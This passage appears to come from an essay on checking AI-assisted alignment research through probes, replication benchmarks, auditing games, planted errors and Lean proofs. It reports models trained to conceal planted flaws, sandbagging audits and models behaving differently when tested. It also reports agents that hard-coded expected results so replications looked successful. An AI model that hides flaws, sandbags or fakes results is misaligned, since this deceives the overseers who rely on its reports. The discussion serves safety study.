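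The most serious criticism came in December 2023, when Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can get a perfect training score without tracking truth at all. A probe could instead track any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, by giving *p* = 1 and *q* = 0 when the question has the property and the reverse when it doesn't. The two always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the formula gives 0, the best possible score. The proof shows that the formula gives no reason to expect a probe to learn truth, but it doesn't show which property a probe will learn.

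On a set of film reviews, probes trained with the usual prompts distinguished positive from negative reviews well, as in the original paper. The researchers then randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes mostly detected Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to use such a probe on a sycophantic tool, because the probe might detect only what the user believes.

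The original accuracy figures held up on a larger model that the first team hadn't tried. The mistake was to infer from them that the method finds knowledge. On the original datasets, the right answer happened to be one of the most prominent yes-or-no features, so a method that finds prominent features would have scored about the same as one that finds truth.

### What later work found

Later results are mixed. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) describes models trained to give false answers in certain contexts. Probes on their middle layers, including some trained without correct answers, often recovered the truth anyway. So models do hold information about what is true that differs from their answers, but it is hard to be sure that a probe has found it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to repair CCS by removing other prominent features first.

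In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and several newer methods on harder datasets. When the statements were political, most methods sorted them by political leaning even if the prompt asked about factual accuracy. No method was reliable, and combining methods helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues think the usual datasets make these methods look more reliable than they are, because truth is prominent in them, about half the examples are true, and every question has a clear answer. Many questions in alignment research probably lack all three properties.

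CCS also shows that human alignment researchers make such mistakes, so a tool that makes them isn't necessarily worse than the people it helps. Nobody has measured the human error rate in alignment research. For machine learning in general, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a long-running effort to reproduce 255 papers without their authors' code, which succeeded for 162 (64%). Some of the failures may have been due to vague descriptions rather than false results.

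Critics took a year to work out what was wrong with the CCS argument. They had the code, they worked in different groups, and nobody had relied on the method for anything dangerous in the meantime. A tool period could provide the same conditions. The critics also had film reviews whose sentiment was known, which let them show that the probe was wrong. This would have been much harder with questions that no person could answer.

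### How well AI can replicate papers

AI could make replication much less work. It is already good at the first kind of check, rerunning the code that authors have released. CORE-Bench tests agents on this, and the best score on its hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). The maintainers then declared the benchmark solved. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* attributes part of the improvement to fixing errors in the grading, so a test's answer key may need checking too.

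Rebuilding is harder. Salunkhe and colleagues gave agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and asked them to reproduce one central result from each.

| What the paper's authors released | Share of papers the best agent reproduced |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent had to train the model | 27% |
| Data only, so the agent had to write the code | 15% |

None of the four models tested was among the strongest available in 2026, so the best agents can probably do better now. But the tested agents failed on most papers even when they had everything they needed. Their most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any of it against the numbers in the paper.

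A failed replication by an agent like this is therefore weak evidence against the paper. Suppose that 80% of papers are right, and an agent reproduces half of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. If it fails on a paper, the chance that the paper is wrong rises only from 20% to 33%.

A successful replication may also mislead, as a system called Faraday illustrates. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained this fairly small model to direct GPT-5.5, which writes the code. In each of 310 tasks, an agent has an hour to recreate a figure that has been blacked out of a paper, on a smaller scale if necessary. An AI judge then scores the attempt. Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of tasks from other sciences, which it had not.

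When Falck and colleagues looked at the runs that Faraday won by the widest margin, they found that its rivals had often put the expected result into the code by hand. One paper claimed that an AI Minecraft player could learn skills and use them on new tasks. The best Claude run gave the player a ready-made set of skills, including the ones that solved the tasks, so it never tested whether the player could learn them. Someone who saw only the finished figure might have counted this as a successful replication.

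Experts don't always agree on what a good replication is. On tasks that Falck and colleagues picked because two AI judges disagreed, the correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.30, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The correlation between the experts' rankings and those of the AI judge used for training was 0.19.

The largest attempt so far was a 19-day public event in 2026, in which 1,221 people used coding agents to check papers accepted at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that they examined 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12%. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, which is a good reason to have more than one team check an important result, and to find out why they disagree before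 believing either.

Most of this evidence concerns the first two kinds of check. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) goes further and has agents test 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences on new data. None of these benchmarks requires an agent to work out, as Farquhar and colleagues did, that a correct number did not mean what it seemed to.

All these systems were agents, but a tool could draft the code for a replication and leave a person to run it. Some of the failures would then matter less. In the NeurIPS test, for example, failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, and a person could keep going. The person would still have to read the code closely enough to notice a result that the tool had hard-coded rather than computed.

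### Models with a planted flaw

A developer can test its checks on something it knows to be wrong. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind in the study of a tampered model that *Preparing for Automated Alignment* mentions.

A success rate from a single model isn't very informative, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country, and was also trained not to admit it. An AI auditor running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

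When the auditor could only chat with the model, one of its ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that examine the model's internal activity were less useful, and one meant to push the model towards honesty lowered the auditor's success to 22.3%. Some tools produced good clues that the auditor ignored or misunderstood.

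The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the flaw. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the flawed behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training may differ from both kinds, so the auditor could succeed far more or far less often on real flaws than on planted ones.

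Every model in this benchmark had a flaw, so an auditor that flagged every model would never have raised a false alarm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game with stricter rules, in which only some models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. To win outright, the auditors had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to each of those models and no more than 50% to any of the other models, and support their accusations with clear evidence.

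A game like this can help with the fourth kind of check. In the honesty example, the developer could train a model to admit failure on coding tasks and lie about medicine, then run its usual tests without telling the testers about the training. If the model passes, passing these tests can't support the claim that a model is honest. If it fails, the developer has ruled out one way the tests could be wrong.

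### Papers with a planted error

The same idea works for research reports. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took descriptions of experiments from published papers and had an AI change about 2% of the text to introduce one flaw. In some cases, the altered experiment measured the wrong thing for the claim it was meant to test. AI judges then had to pick the sounder of the two versions. They saw each of the 1,858 pairs twice, in opposite orders, and were marked correct only if they were right both times.

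Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, among the best results, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers had removed pairs that some models found easy, so the score for typical flaws would be higher. Human checkers estimated that 86% of the pairs were valid, so some of the supposed errors may not have been errors.

The judges sometimes justified preferring a flawed design by saying that it gave more detail, followed common practice or openly disclosed the step that made it flawed. In one case, a model gave opposite opinions of the same step depending on which version came first. All these habits would favor a tool that drafts careful-sounding papers, whether or not anyone intended that.

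Choosing between two versions is also easier than ordinary reviewing, because an ordinary reviewer isn't told that the paper contains an error. *FLAWS* (2025) cites a small study in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked to review a paper but did better when asked specifically to look for errors.

Tests with planted errors may overstate how well reviewers catch real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that every AI review system it tested did worse on real mistakes than on mistakes that an AI had inserted. The inserted mistakes may be easier to spot because they read slightly unnaturally.

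Planted errors are nevertheless one of the few ways to estimate a false acceptance rate. If reviewers catch all of *n* planted errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on their rate of missing such errors is about 3/*n*. To show that reviewers meet section 3's limits on that rate, a developer would need them to catch about 250 planted errors without a miss for the easier problem, where the limit is about 1.2%, and about 3,000 for the harder one, where it is 0.1%. A developer could perhaps manage 250, but the test would cover only the kinds of errors that somebody thought to plant.

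### Questions the tool has not seen answered

Finished research can also supply known answers if the tool has not read it. A tool that has read about Farquhar and colleagues' paper can explain what was wrong with CCS, but that is little evidence of whether it would have found the problem by itself. So the test has to use work that is newer than the tool's training data or still unpublished, as Kirgis and colleagues did with their two NeurIPS submissions.

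Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, chose five papers from 2025 for this reason. They kept each paper's data and scoring code, removed the new method, and asked an agent running GPT-5 to invent its own. The agent beat the existing methods in only one of 15 runs, though in that run it also beat the paper's own solution. GPT-5 is now an old model, and 2025 papers are no longer new to current models, so the test needs to be updated regularly with newer papers.

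For alignment research, a better test would require a conclusion instead of a method. The developer could give the tool the set-up and results of a recent study, leave out the published interpretation and any later criticism, and ask what the results establish. The main obstacle is that conceptual alignment research has few studies whose correct interpretation is known.

### Writing the method down first

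Some errors come from choices made after seeing the results, such as picking the best of 150 methods. One remedy is preregistration, in which the team commits to a description of its method in advance. The team states which models and data it will use, how many runs it will do, and what result would count against the claim. If it uses an AI tool, the description should also cover the tool's version, the questions the team will ask it, and the number of drafts.

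Some replication studies set their plans in advance. Salunkhe and colleagues chose the result to reproduce, the acceptable margin of error and the computing budget for each paper before any agent started, so that nobody could later call a near miss a success. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks*, a study of whether AI agents can reproduce results in psychology, preregistered its plans for 140 runs on 16 papers.

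In the honesty example, the team could commit to the prediction that if the training method makes models honest, false claims about medicine will also fall by at least half. If they don't, the team can't decide afterwards that medicine was never a fair test. A second team could then rebuild the method from the frozen description without knowing the first team's result, so it couldn't adjust its code until the numbers matched.

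Fixing a method's description in advance doesn't make its measure valid. The CCS team could have written down every step beforehand and still got 71.2% accuracy. It would have helped to specify what a truth-finding probe should do when the prompt mentions somebody's opinion, but someone would already have had to think of a case like Alice's.

It is also useful only if reviewers look for it. Litvak removed one psychology paper's statements about preregistration and about having reported every measure. A careful reviewer would have asked whether the paper had left anything out, but none of the AI systems did.

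### What it costs and who would pay

The simplest checks take almost no effort. If an AI can do the work, even a serious attempt to replicate a paper takes little effort compared with the original research.

| Check | Approximate cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| One AI review by GPT-5.5 | $0.30 per paper | Litvak |
| One review by Refine.ink, a commercial AI service | $50 per paper | Litvak |
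| An agent reruns released code (CORE-Bench) | $4 | Garikaparthi and colleagues |
| An agent rebuilds a paper from scratch (PaperBench) | $466 | Garikaparthi and colleagues |
| Computing time for one NeurIPS replication | At most $192 | Salunkhe and colleagues |
| An expert ranks a few replications of one figure | £150, plus bonuses | Falck and colleagues |

Expert judgement is the expensive part. Falck and colleagues collected 117 expert rankings, which at £150 each comes to about £17,500.

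Researchers have had little reason to do this work for free, since journals and conferences mostly reward new results. That is slowly changing. NeurIPS now invites papers that replicate published claims, including with AI tools. Litvak reports that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have agreed to add Refine.ink's assessments to their journals' submission process. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the company offered $4,000 in prizes for the ICML event and $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants. If people used all of it, that was less than $9 per paper, not counting participants' time.

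None of these sponsors would pay for a careful human replication of the studies behind one company's safety assessment. The company itself is the obvious candidate to fund one, and could easily afford it. If replicating a study took 1,000 hours, roughly Leike's figure for writing a paper, ten key studies would take 10,000 hours, or between five and six years of one person's work. A team of 20 could do that in a few months, and a developer in a tool period would have that much time.

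The company should probably not choose the replicators, because it has an interest in the answer. It could pay a government institute or an independent fund to choose them. The replicators would also need access to the models, some of them unreleased, and a developer may be more reluctant to give them access than to pay for the work.

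## Formal proofs and what they leave unchecked

If a claim can be stated as a theorem, a computer can check a proof of it without anyone having to judge whether the argument is convincing. Mathematicians mostly do this with a program called Lean. The author writes a statement and a proof in Lean's language, and a small part of the program, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems or the rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

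*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example of a wrong argument for a true theorem. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument relies on the factorisation (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and the claim that neither factor is negative. A hurried reader might accept this, but at *x* = 0 the expression is 1 and the supposed factorisation gives −1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean would reject the wrong one however well the argument was written.

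Language models have often produced longer arguments of this sort. In *Gödel Test* (September 2025), Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi gave GPT-5 five fairly simple new problems in combinatorial optimisation. The model came close to solving three and failed on the other two. Bowkis and colleagues cite the paper as an example of a model producing compelling but false proofs. Models have become far better at mathematics since, but a proof checker would have rejected false proofs in 2025 too, because it works the same way however capable the author is.

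This makes proof checking the strongest defence against convincing mistakes, and people can use it fully with a non-agentic tool. The tool drafts a proof, and a person runs Lean on it. If Lean rejects a step, the person includes the error message in the next request.

### Two proofs that AI systems wrote in 2026

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair.

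In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had written a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean could check. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. By comparison, a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

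The second case is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents directed by the company Axiom Math formalized the proof in Lean in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the problems found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing assumptions, but that 34 were noteworthy.

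The most serious error was in the published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, although the theorem itself is true (Cook, 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*). Human reviewers had missed this convincing mistake, and the attempt to formalise the proof exposed it. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes taking another route to the theorem.

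### Bugs in the checker

Proof checkers are programs, so they have bugs. In July 2026, Lean accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. An older version of an independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

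Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case where an independent checker had caught such an error after the main one missed it. Lean has since added four more checkers. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote one of them, under close human supervision, and proved that it is consistent. The proof rules out one large class of bugs, but the software used to build and run the checker could still contain others.

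These bugs are probably a small part of the problem for alignment research, because anyone can run an old proof through a new checker, and a developer in a tool period would have time to do so. A more serious worry is that a checker with no bugs correctly verifies a proof of the wrong theorem.

### Proving the wrong theorem

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, shows in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) how easily a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Two lines of Lean appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean processes them without reporting an error. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

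That slip is fairly harmless because nobody could prove the statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a worse example. A standard theorem is that every continuous function on a compact set (such as the numbers from 0 to 1) reaches a maximum, meaning there is a point *x* where the function is at least as large as at every other point *y*. If the author swaps the order of "there is an *x*" and "for every *y*", the statement becomes that for every *y* there is some *x* where the function is at least as large as at *y*. This is trivially true, since *x* can be *y* itself. Lean would accept the proof, but it wouldn't show that the function reaches a maximum.

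A theorem that is hard to prove offers some protection against mistaken definitions. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those of the 26 exceptional groups. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The theorem is that the list of groups is complete, so a wrongly defined group would probably leave a gap and make the theorem false. An alignment theorem that turned out to be easy to prove would not provide this kind of evidence for its definitions.

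Readers may also assume that a formal proof covers more than it does. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of the theorems it published in October 2026. Buzzard points out in a post on Xena that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

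Even if the theorem is the right one, the proof in the paper may differ from the one Lean checked. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 to put the mistaken factorisation argument into Lean, it returned a correct proof with the right factors. They also found less obvious differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. For example, one estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean version needs five. They don't claim the written proof is wrong, and the Lean proof establishes the theorem either way. But such differences matter if people reuse the written reasoning, because a developer who adapts a paper's argument to a new AI system may be relying on steps that Lean never checked.

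### Checking that a statement means what people intended

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had several AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 wrote statements that Lean could process in 87.2% of cases, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference came from real errors in translation.

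The agent could read Lean's error messages and try again. This explained most of its improvement in writing statements that Lean could process, but nearly half of that improvement came from statements that failed the check on meaning. The agent sometimes fixed the errors that Lean reported by changing the theorem.

Newer models do much better. When GPT-5.2 judged translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it rejected 54, and a further review found real errors in only four of those. So misstatements of textbook mathematics may soon be rare. But the human reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a translation was faithful, even though textbooks use definitions that mathematicians agree on. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a statement's meaning also depends on the surrounding text and on unwritten conventions.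 Alignment research has fewer settled conventions to rely on.

A low error rate among formal statements also isn't enough if people keep only the ones a tool can prove. In two audits by Zhang and colleagues, human reviewers rejected about 4% of the statements the AI judges had accepted. Suppose a tool writes 100 formal versions of a safety claim, of which 96 are faithful and 4 are too weak. If it can prove all the weak ones but only one in 1,000 of the faithful ones, about 98% of the versions it proves will be too weak. The same selection effect makes a researcher's first convincing draft unreliable, but here all the proofs are valid.

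People can avoid much of this by settling the statement before the tool looks for a proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. A person writes the statement in a trusted file, and a program called comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. Anthropic used a comparator to check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem against the one in Lean's main library. This check prevents the tool from changing the statement, but the person may still have chosen the wrong statement to prove.

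*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) combines several checks on the statement itself. An AI compares the formal and informal versions. Separately, an AI translates the formal version back into ordinary language to see whether the meaning has survived. A numerical check tests the statement on specific numbers, and a vacuity check looks for statements that are only trivially true, for example because nothing can meet their conditions. No single check is sufficient, so any serious mismatch stops a statement from being accepted automatically.

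### A true theorem about honesty that guarantees nothing

Suppose the developer in the honesty example wants a guarantee instead of another test. It asks a tool to design a system that provably never asserts what it believes to be false. The tool proposes a filter. For each question *x*, the model must give an answer and a confidence *c*(*x*) between 0 and 1, and the filter releases the answer only if *c*(*x*) is at least 0.5. The tool then writes two definitions and a theorem:

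- The model *believes its answer is false* if *c*(*x*) < 0.5.
- A system is *honest* if it never releases an answer that the model believes is false.
- **Theorem.** Whatever the model, the filtered system is honest.

The proof takes one line. If the filter released the answer, then *c*(*x*) was at least 0.5, so it was not below 0.5. Lean would accept this immediately. The theorem also covers every possible question, which no amount of testing could do, including questions about situations that nobody can stage.

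A model could claim to have finished every impossible coding task and always report a confidence of 0.99. All of these claims would be false, but the system would still count as honest under the theorem. The first definition is too weak because it treats the model's reported confidence as its actual belief.

The fault is easy to see in three lines but would be much harder to spot among thousands of lines of Lean, especially if the tool had named the definition `believes`. The theorem would pass the numerical check because it is true, and would probably pass the vacuity check because the filter does release answers. Translating the theorem back into ordinary language could reveal the problem, but only if the translator works from the definition and ignores its name.

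A better test is to apply the theorem's definition of honesty to a system that everyone agrees is dishonest. If the system meets the definition, the definition is too weak. Developers could collect such systems, like the models with planted flaws in the last section, and test every proposed definition on them. This would catch only weaknesses that show up in a system somebody thought to include.

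The developer could strengthen the definition by replacing the reported confidence with a probe's reading of the model's internal activity. The theorem would remain true and its proof would barely change. But the guarantee would then depend on the probe's accuracy, and CCS showed how a probe can track something other than truth.

### When the assumptions don't hold

A theorem with good definitions can still rest on an assumption that is false for the real system. Suppose a model makes no false reports on 3,000 randomly chosen tasks. A standard theorem then gives 95% confidence that it makes false reports on fewer than about 0.1% of tasks from the same pool. If the developer releases the model to people who ask about other things, or if the model recognises the tests and behaves differently elsewhere, the theorem is still true but no longer applies.

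A proof about a trained network may treat it as an exact mathematical function, even though the chips that run it round numbers. The proof may also apply to only one set of parameters, which the developer later changes. Engineers can deal with both problems by proving that rounding errors stay small and by redoing the proof after each change. But nobody can prove an assumption such as "the model has learned to pursue the goal we trained it on", which is what people originally wanted to know.

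"Safe" is even harder to define, because people don't agree on what it means. If a safe system is one that never contributes to harm, a system that refuses every request is safe, and one that gives good medical advice may not be, because some patients will have side effects. Defining safety as following the user's instructions doesn't protect other people. Writing a formal definition helps by forcing researchers to make such choices explicit, but they can't use Lean to decide which choice to make.

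### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think these difficulties are manageable. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, propose building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world. A safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a proof, which people can check, that the system meets the specification in that model, or that the probability of failure is below some limit.

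With an insulin pump, for example, the world model describes how food and insulin change a patient's blood sugar, and the specification requires blood sugar to stay between two limits. An AI proposes a schedule of doses, with a proof that the schedule keeps blood sugar within those limits for every patient and meal the world model covers. The doctor doesn't need to trust the AI or understand how it found the schedule. But if the world model leaves out exercise, the schedule could be dangerous for a patient who goes running.

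Formal proofs are attractive mainly because they cover every situation in the model, while tests cover only the situations somebody tried. The approach also lets people concentrate on the model and the specification, which they may be able to read and argue about, unlike the billions of parameters in a neural network. It suits a period of tool AI because a tool could help draft the model, the specification and the proof without anyone having to let it act.

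The expert labour needed for formal proofs used to be a strong objection to the approach, but the results of 2026 have weakened it a lot. The proof checker that Claude wrote is especially relevant, since an AI both produced a useful program and proved an important property of it. In 2024, the British research agency ARIA also launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on the approach led by Dalrymple. However, reducing the labour needed for proofs doesn't make it any easier to find the right specification.

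Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes the main objection, which is that a proof is about symbols, so it guarantees something about the world only if its model of the world is accurate. Many of the AI dangers that worry people most involve biology or human behaviour, which nobody can model nearly well enough. No mathematical model can yet predict what a new virus would do in every human body, or how millions of people would respond to a persuasive argument.

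One reply is that a model can be cautious without being accurate. If nobody knows how strongly a patient responds to insulin, the model can allow for anything from half to twice the usual response, and the proof must hold across that range. Engineers often handle uncertainty this way. But the wider the range, the fewer actions anyone can prove safe. If the model had to cover everything people might do with a piece of advice, almost no advice could probably be proved safe.

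Another reply is to verify an AI's output instead of the AI itself. If each dosing schedule comes with its own proof, nobody has to prove that the network that produced it has good intentions. This seems right for narrow tasks where the system being controlled can be modeled well, such as a pump or a power grid, and it could make AI much more useful without making it more dangerous. It helps less when the output is a proposal for aligning a superhuman agent, because proving that the proposal works would require a model of that agent and of the people it deals with. Writing such a model is conceptual research, which is the hardest kind to check.

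### What researchers could formalise now

Some alignment questions are already precise enough for a useful proof.

| Question | What a proof could settle | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Can an output avoid the safety monitor? | Whether the surrounding software always sends outputs to the monitor first | Whether the monitor recognises harmful outputs |
| Could a dishonest model get a perfect training score? | Whether such a model is possible | Whether training would produce it |
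| How often will the model fail? | A limit on the failure rate for random tasks from the tested pool | Whether real tasks resemble that pool |
| Could a slightly altered image fool a small network? | Whether any alteration up to a given size would do so | Whether an attacker would stay within that size |
| Will the next system be honest when nobody can check? | Nothing yet, for lack of a good definition | Nearly everything |

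The question about training scores may be the most promising, because proving that a method can fail requires much less than proving that it works. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a CCS probe could get a perfect score while tracking an irrelevant property. They used only the method's scoring formula and one example that satisfied it for the wrong reason, without having to define honesty or model the world. A tool could look for similar counterexamples to each new training method, and Lean could confirm the ones it found before anyone relied on the method.

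## When a tool period does more harm than good

Replication, planted errors and formal proofs would reduce the number of unsound results that people accept, but people would still accept some. A tool period could still be worth having if what people would do instead would turn out worse.

### Working without AI, or leaving the work to agents

Without AI help, people doing alignment research would still make mistakes, as the researchers who proposed CCS did, but they would produce fewer results and could spend longer on each. Clymer, who is optimistic about AI-assisted research, guessed in the discussion of *Training AI to do alignment research* that people would be fine if they had a really long time to work on safety. A critic replied that most groups that set out to solve alignment would at some point decide to do something else.

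Getting that much time would be hard, because everyone would have to wait, including the people who use AI to build more capable systems.

The other alternative is to let agents do the research. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* shows the attraction by imagining 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers running at ten times human speed. In six months they would do 50,000 researcher-years of work. A tool can't match this, because a person has to ask each question and read each answer.

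Less capable agents might also help a lot. A commenter on Clymer's post thought that AI systems able to do week-long machine-learning tasks, but with no interesting ideas, could plausibly speed up safety work by 5 to 10 times. Another objected that this would require more than 90% of the work to consist of such tasks. A fivefold speed-up would require AI to do 80% of the work even if it did its share instantly, and explaining the tasks and fixing mistakes would also take time.

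Agents bring extra dangers. Bengio and colleagues consider it particularly dangerous to use them to develop smarter AI. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents may eventually invent the metrics they try to improve, so a hidden flaw in one metric would affect all research that relied on it. But Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that developers who refuse to leave decisions to AI will find it harder and harder to compete. A tool period would therefore probably not last unless the main competitors also kept to it.

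### A small model of the choice

A simple model shows when AI tools reduce the risk of disaster and when they increase it. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

| How the research ends | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| People accept a sound solution | 5% | 25% |
| People accept an unsound solution | 10% | 40% |
| People accept no solution | 85% | 35% |

If people accept a sound solution, they build the more capable system safely. If they accept an unsound one, they build it and cause a disaster. If they accept none, they hold back with probability *h*, and otherwise they go ahead and cause a disaster. So:

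risk without tools = 0.10 + 0.85(1 − *h*) = 0.95 − 0.85*h*

risk with tools = 0.40 + 0.35(1 − *h*) = 0.75 − 0.35*h*

The two are equal when *h* is 0.4. Above that, tools raise the risk.

| Chance that people hold back (*h*) | Risk without tools | Risk with tools |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 68% |
| 0.4 | 61% | 61% |
| 0.6 | 44% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 27% | 47% |
| 1 | 10% | 40% |

The tools make people 20 percentage points more likely to accept a sound solution and 30 points more likely to accept an unsound one, so 60% of the additional acceptances are unsound. Without the tools, people in those cases would have had no solution and would have gone ahead anyway with probability 1 − *h*. In general, tools do more harm than good when the unsound share of the additional acceptances is greater than 1 − *h*.

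A tool can raise the risk even if its solutions are better than those people find by themselves, because people accept a solution much more often with a tool. In this example, 38% of the solutions people accept with tools are sound (25 out of 65), compared with 33% without (5 out of 15).

The more cautious people are, the better the tools and the checks need to be. People who have agreed to a tool period have already shown that they are willing to wait, so *h* is probably high. If *h* is 0.9, tools do harm unless fewer than 10% of the additional acceptances are unsound. In a reckless race where *h* is 0.1, tools help even if 80% of the additional acceptances are unsound.

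However, a tool period is also a decision to wait, and the model can compare it with the alternatives if *h* differs between them.

| Option | *h* | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits, and people work without AI | 0.8 | 27% |
| Everyone waits, and people use AI tools | 0.8 | 47% |
| Nobody has agreed to wait, and agents do the research | 0.2 | 68% |
| Nobody has agreed to wait, and safety researchers work without AI | 0.2 | 78% |

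The table uses the same chances of accepting a solution for agents as for tools, and it leaves out the danger from the agents themselves. On these numbers, false confidence is a good reason to prefer waiting without tools, if people can manage that, but not a reason to prefer a race.

### Whether AI advice stops people saying "I don't know"

Whether a tool period does more harm than good depends largely on the assumption that tools make people more likely to accept some solution. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested something similar in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer.

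In the first experiment, participants declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask an AI for advice. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect was about as large when the advice appeared automatically. In the experiment that measured confidence without money at stake, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9, although accuracy fell.

Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. In one version, they gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, and the researchers reminded them of this before every question. Those with AI advice then declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, compared with 41% for those without it.

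The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, so we can infer little about AI advice in general from the fall in accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more favourable case, in which people's accuracy was 37.0% without help and 48.8% after seeing an AI's prediction and explanation. But the explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate.

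Alignment researchers deciding whether to trust a safety method should be much more careful than people answering questions about films. Still, the participants lost most of their willingness to leave a question open after only reading advice, as the users of a tool would.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, every unsound solution is fatal. In reality, some might work well enough, or somebody might notice the flaw in time. If half of them were harmless, tools would raise the risk only when *h* was above 0.7. But people who know they have no solution may take more precautions than people who think they have one. If all unsound solutions are fatal and those precautions prevent half the disasters, tools raise the risk at any value of *h*.

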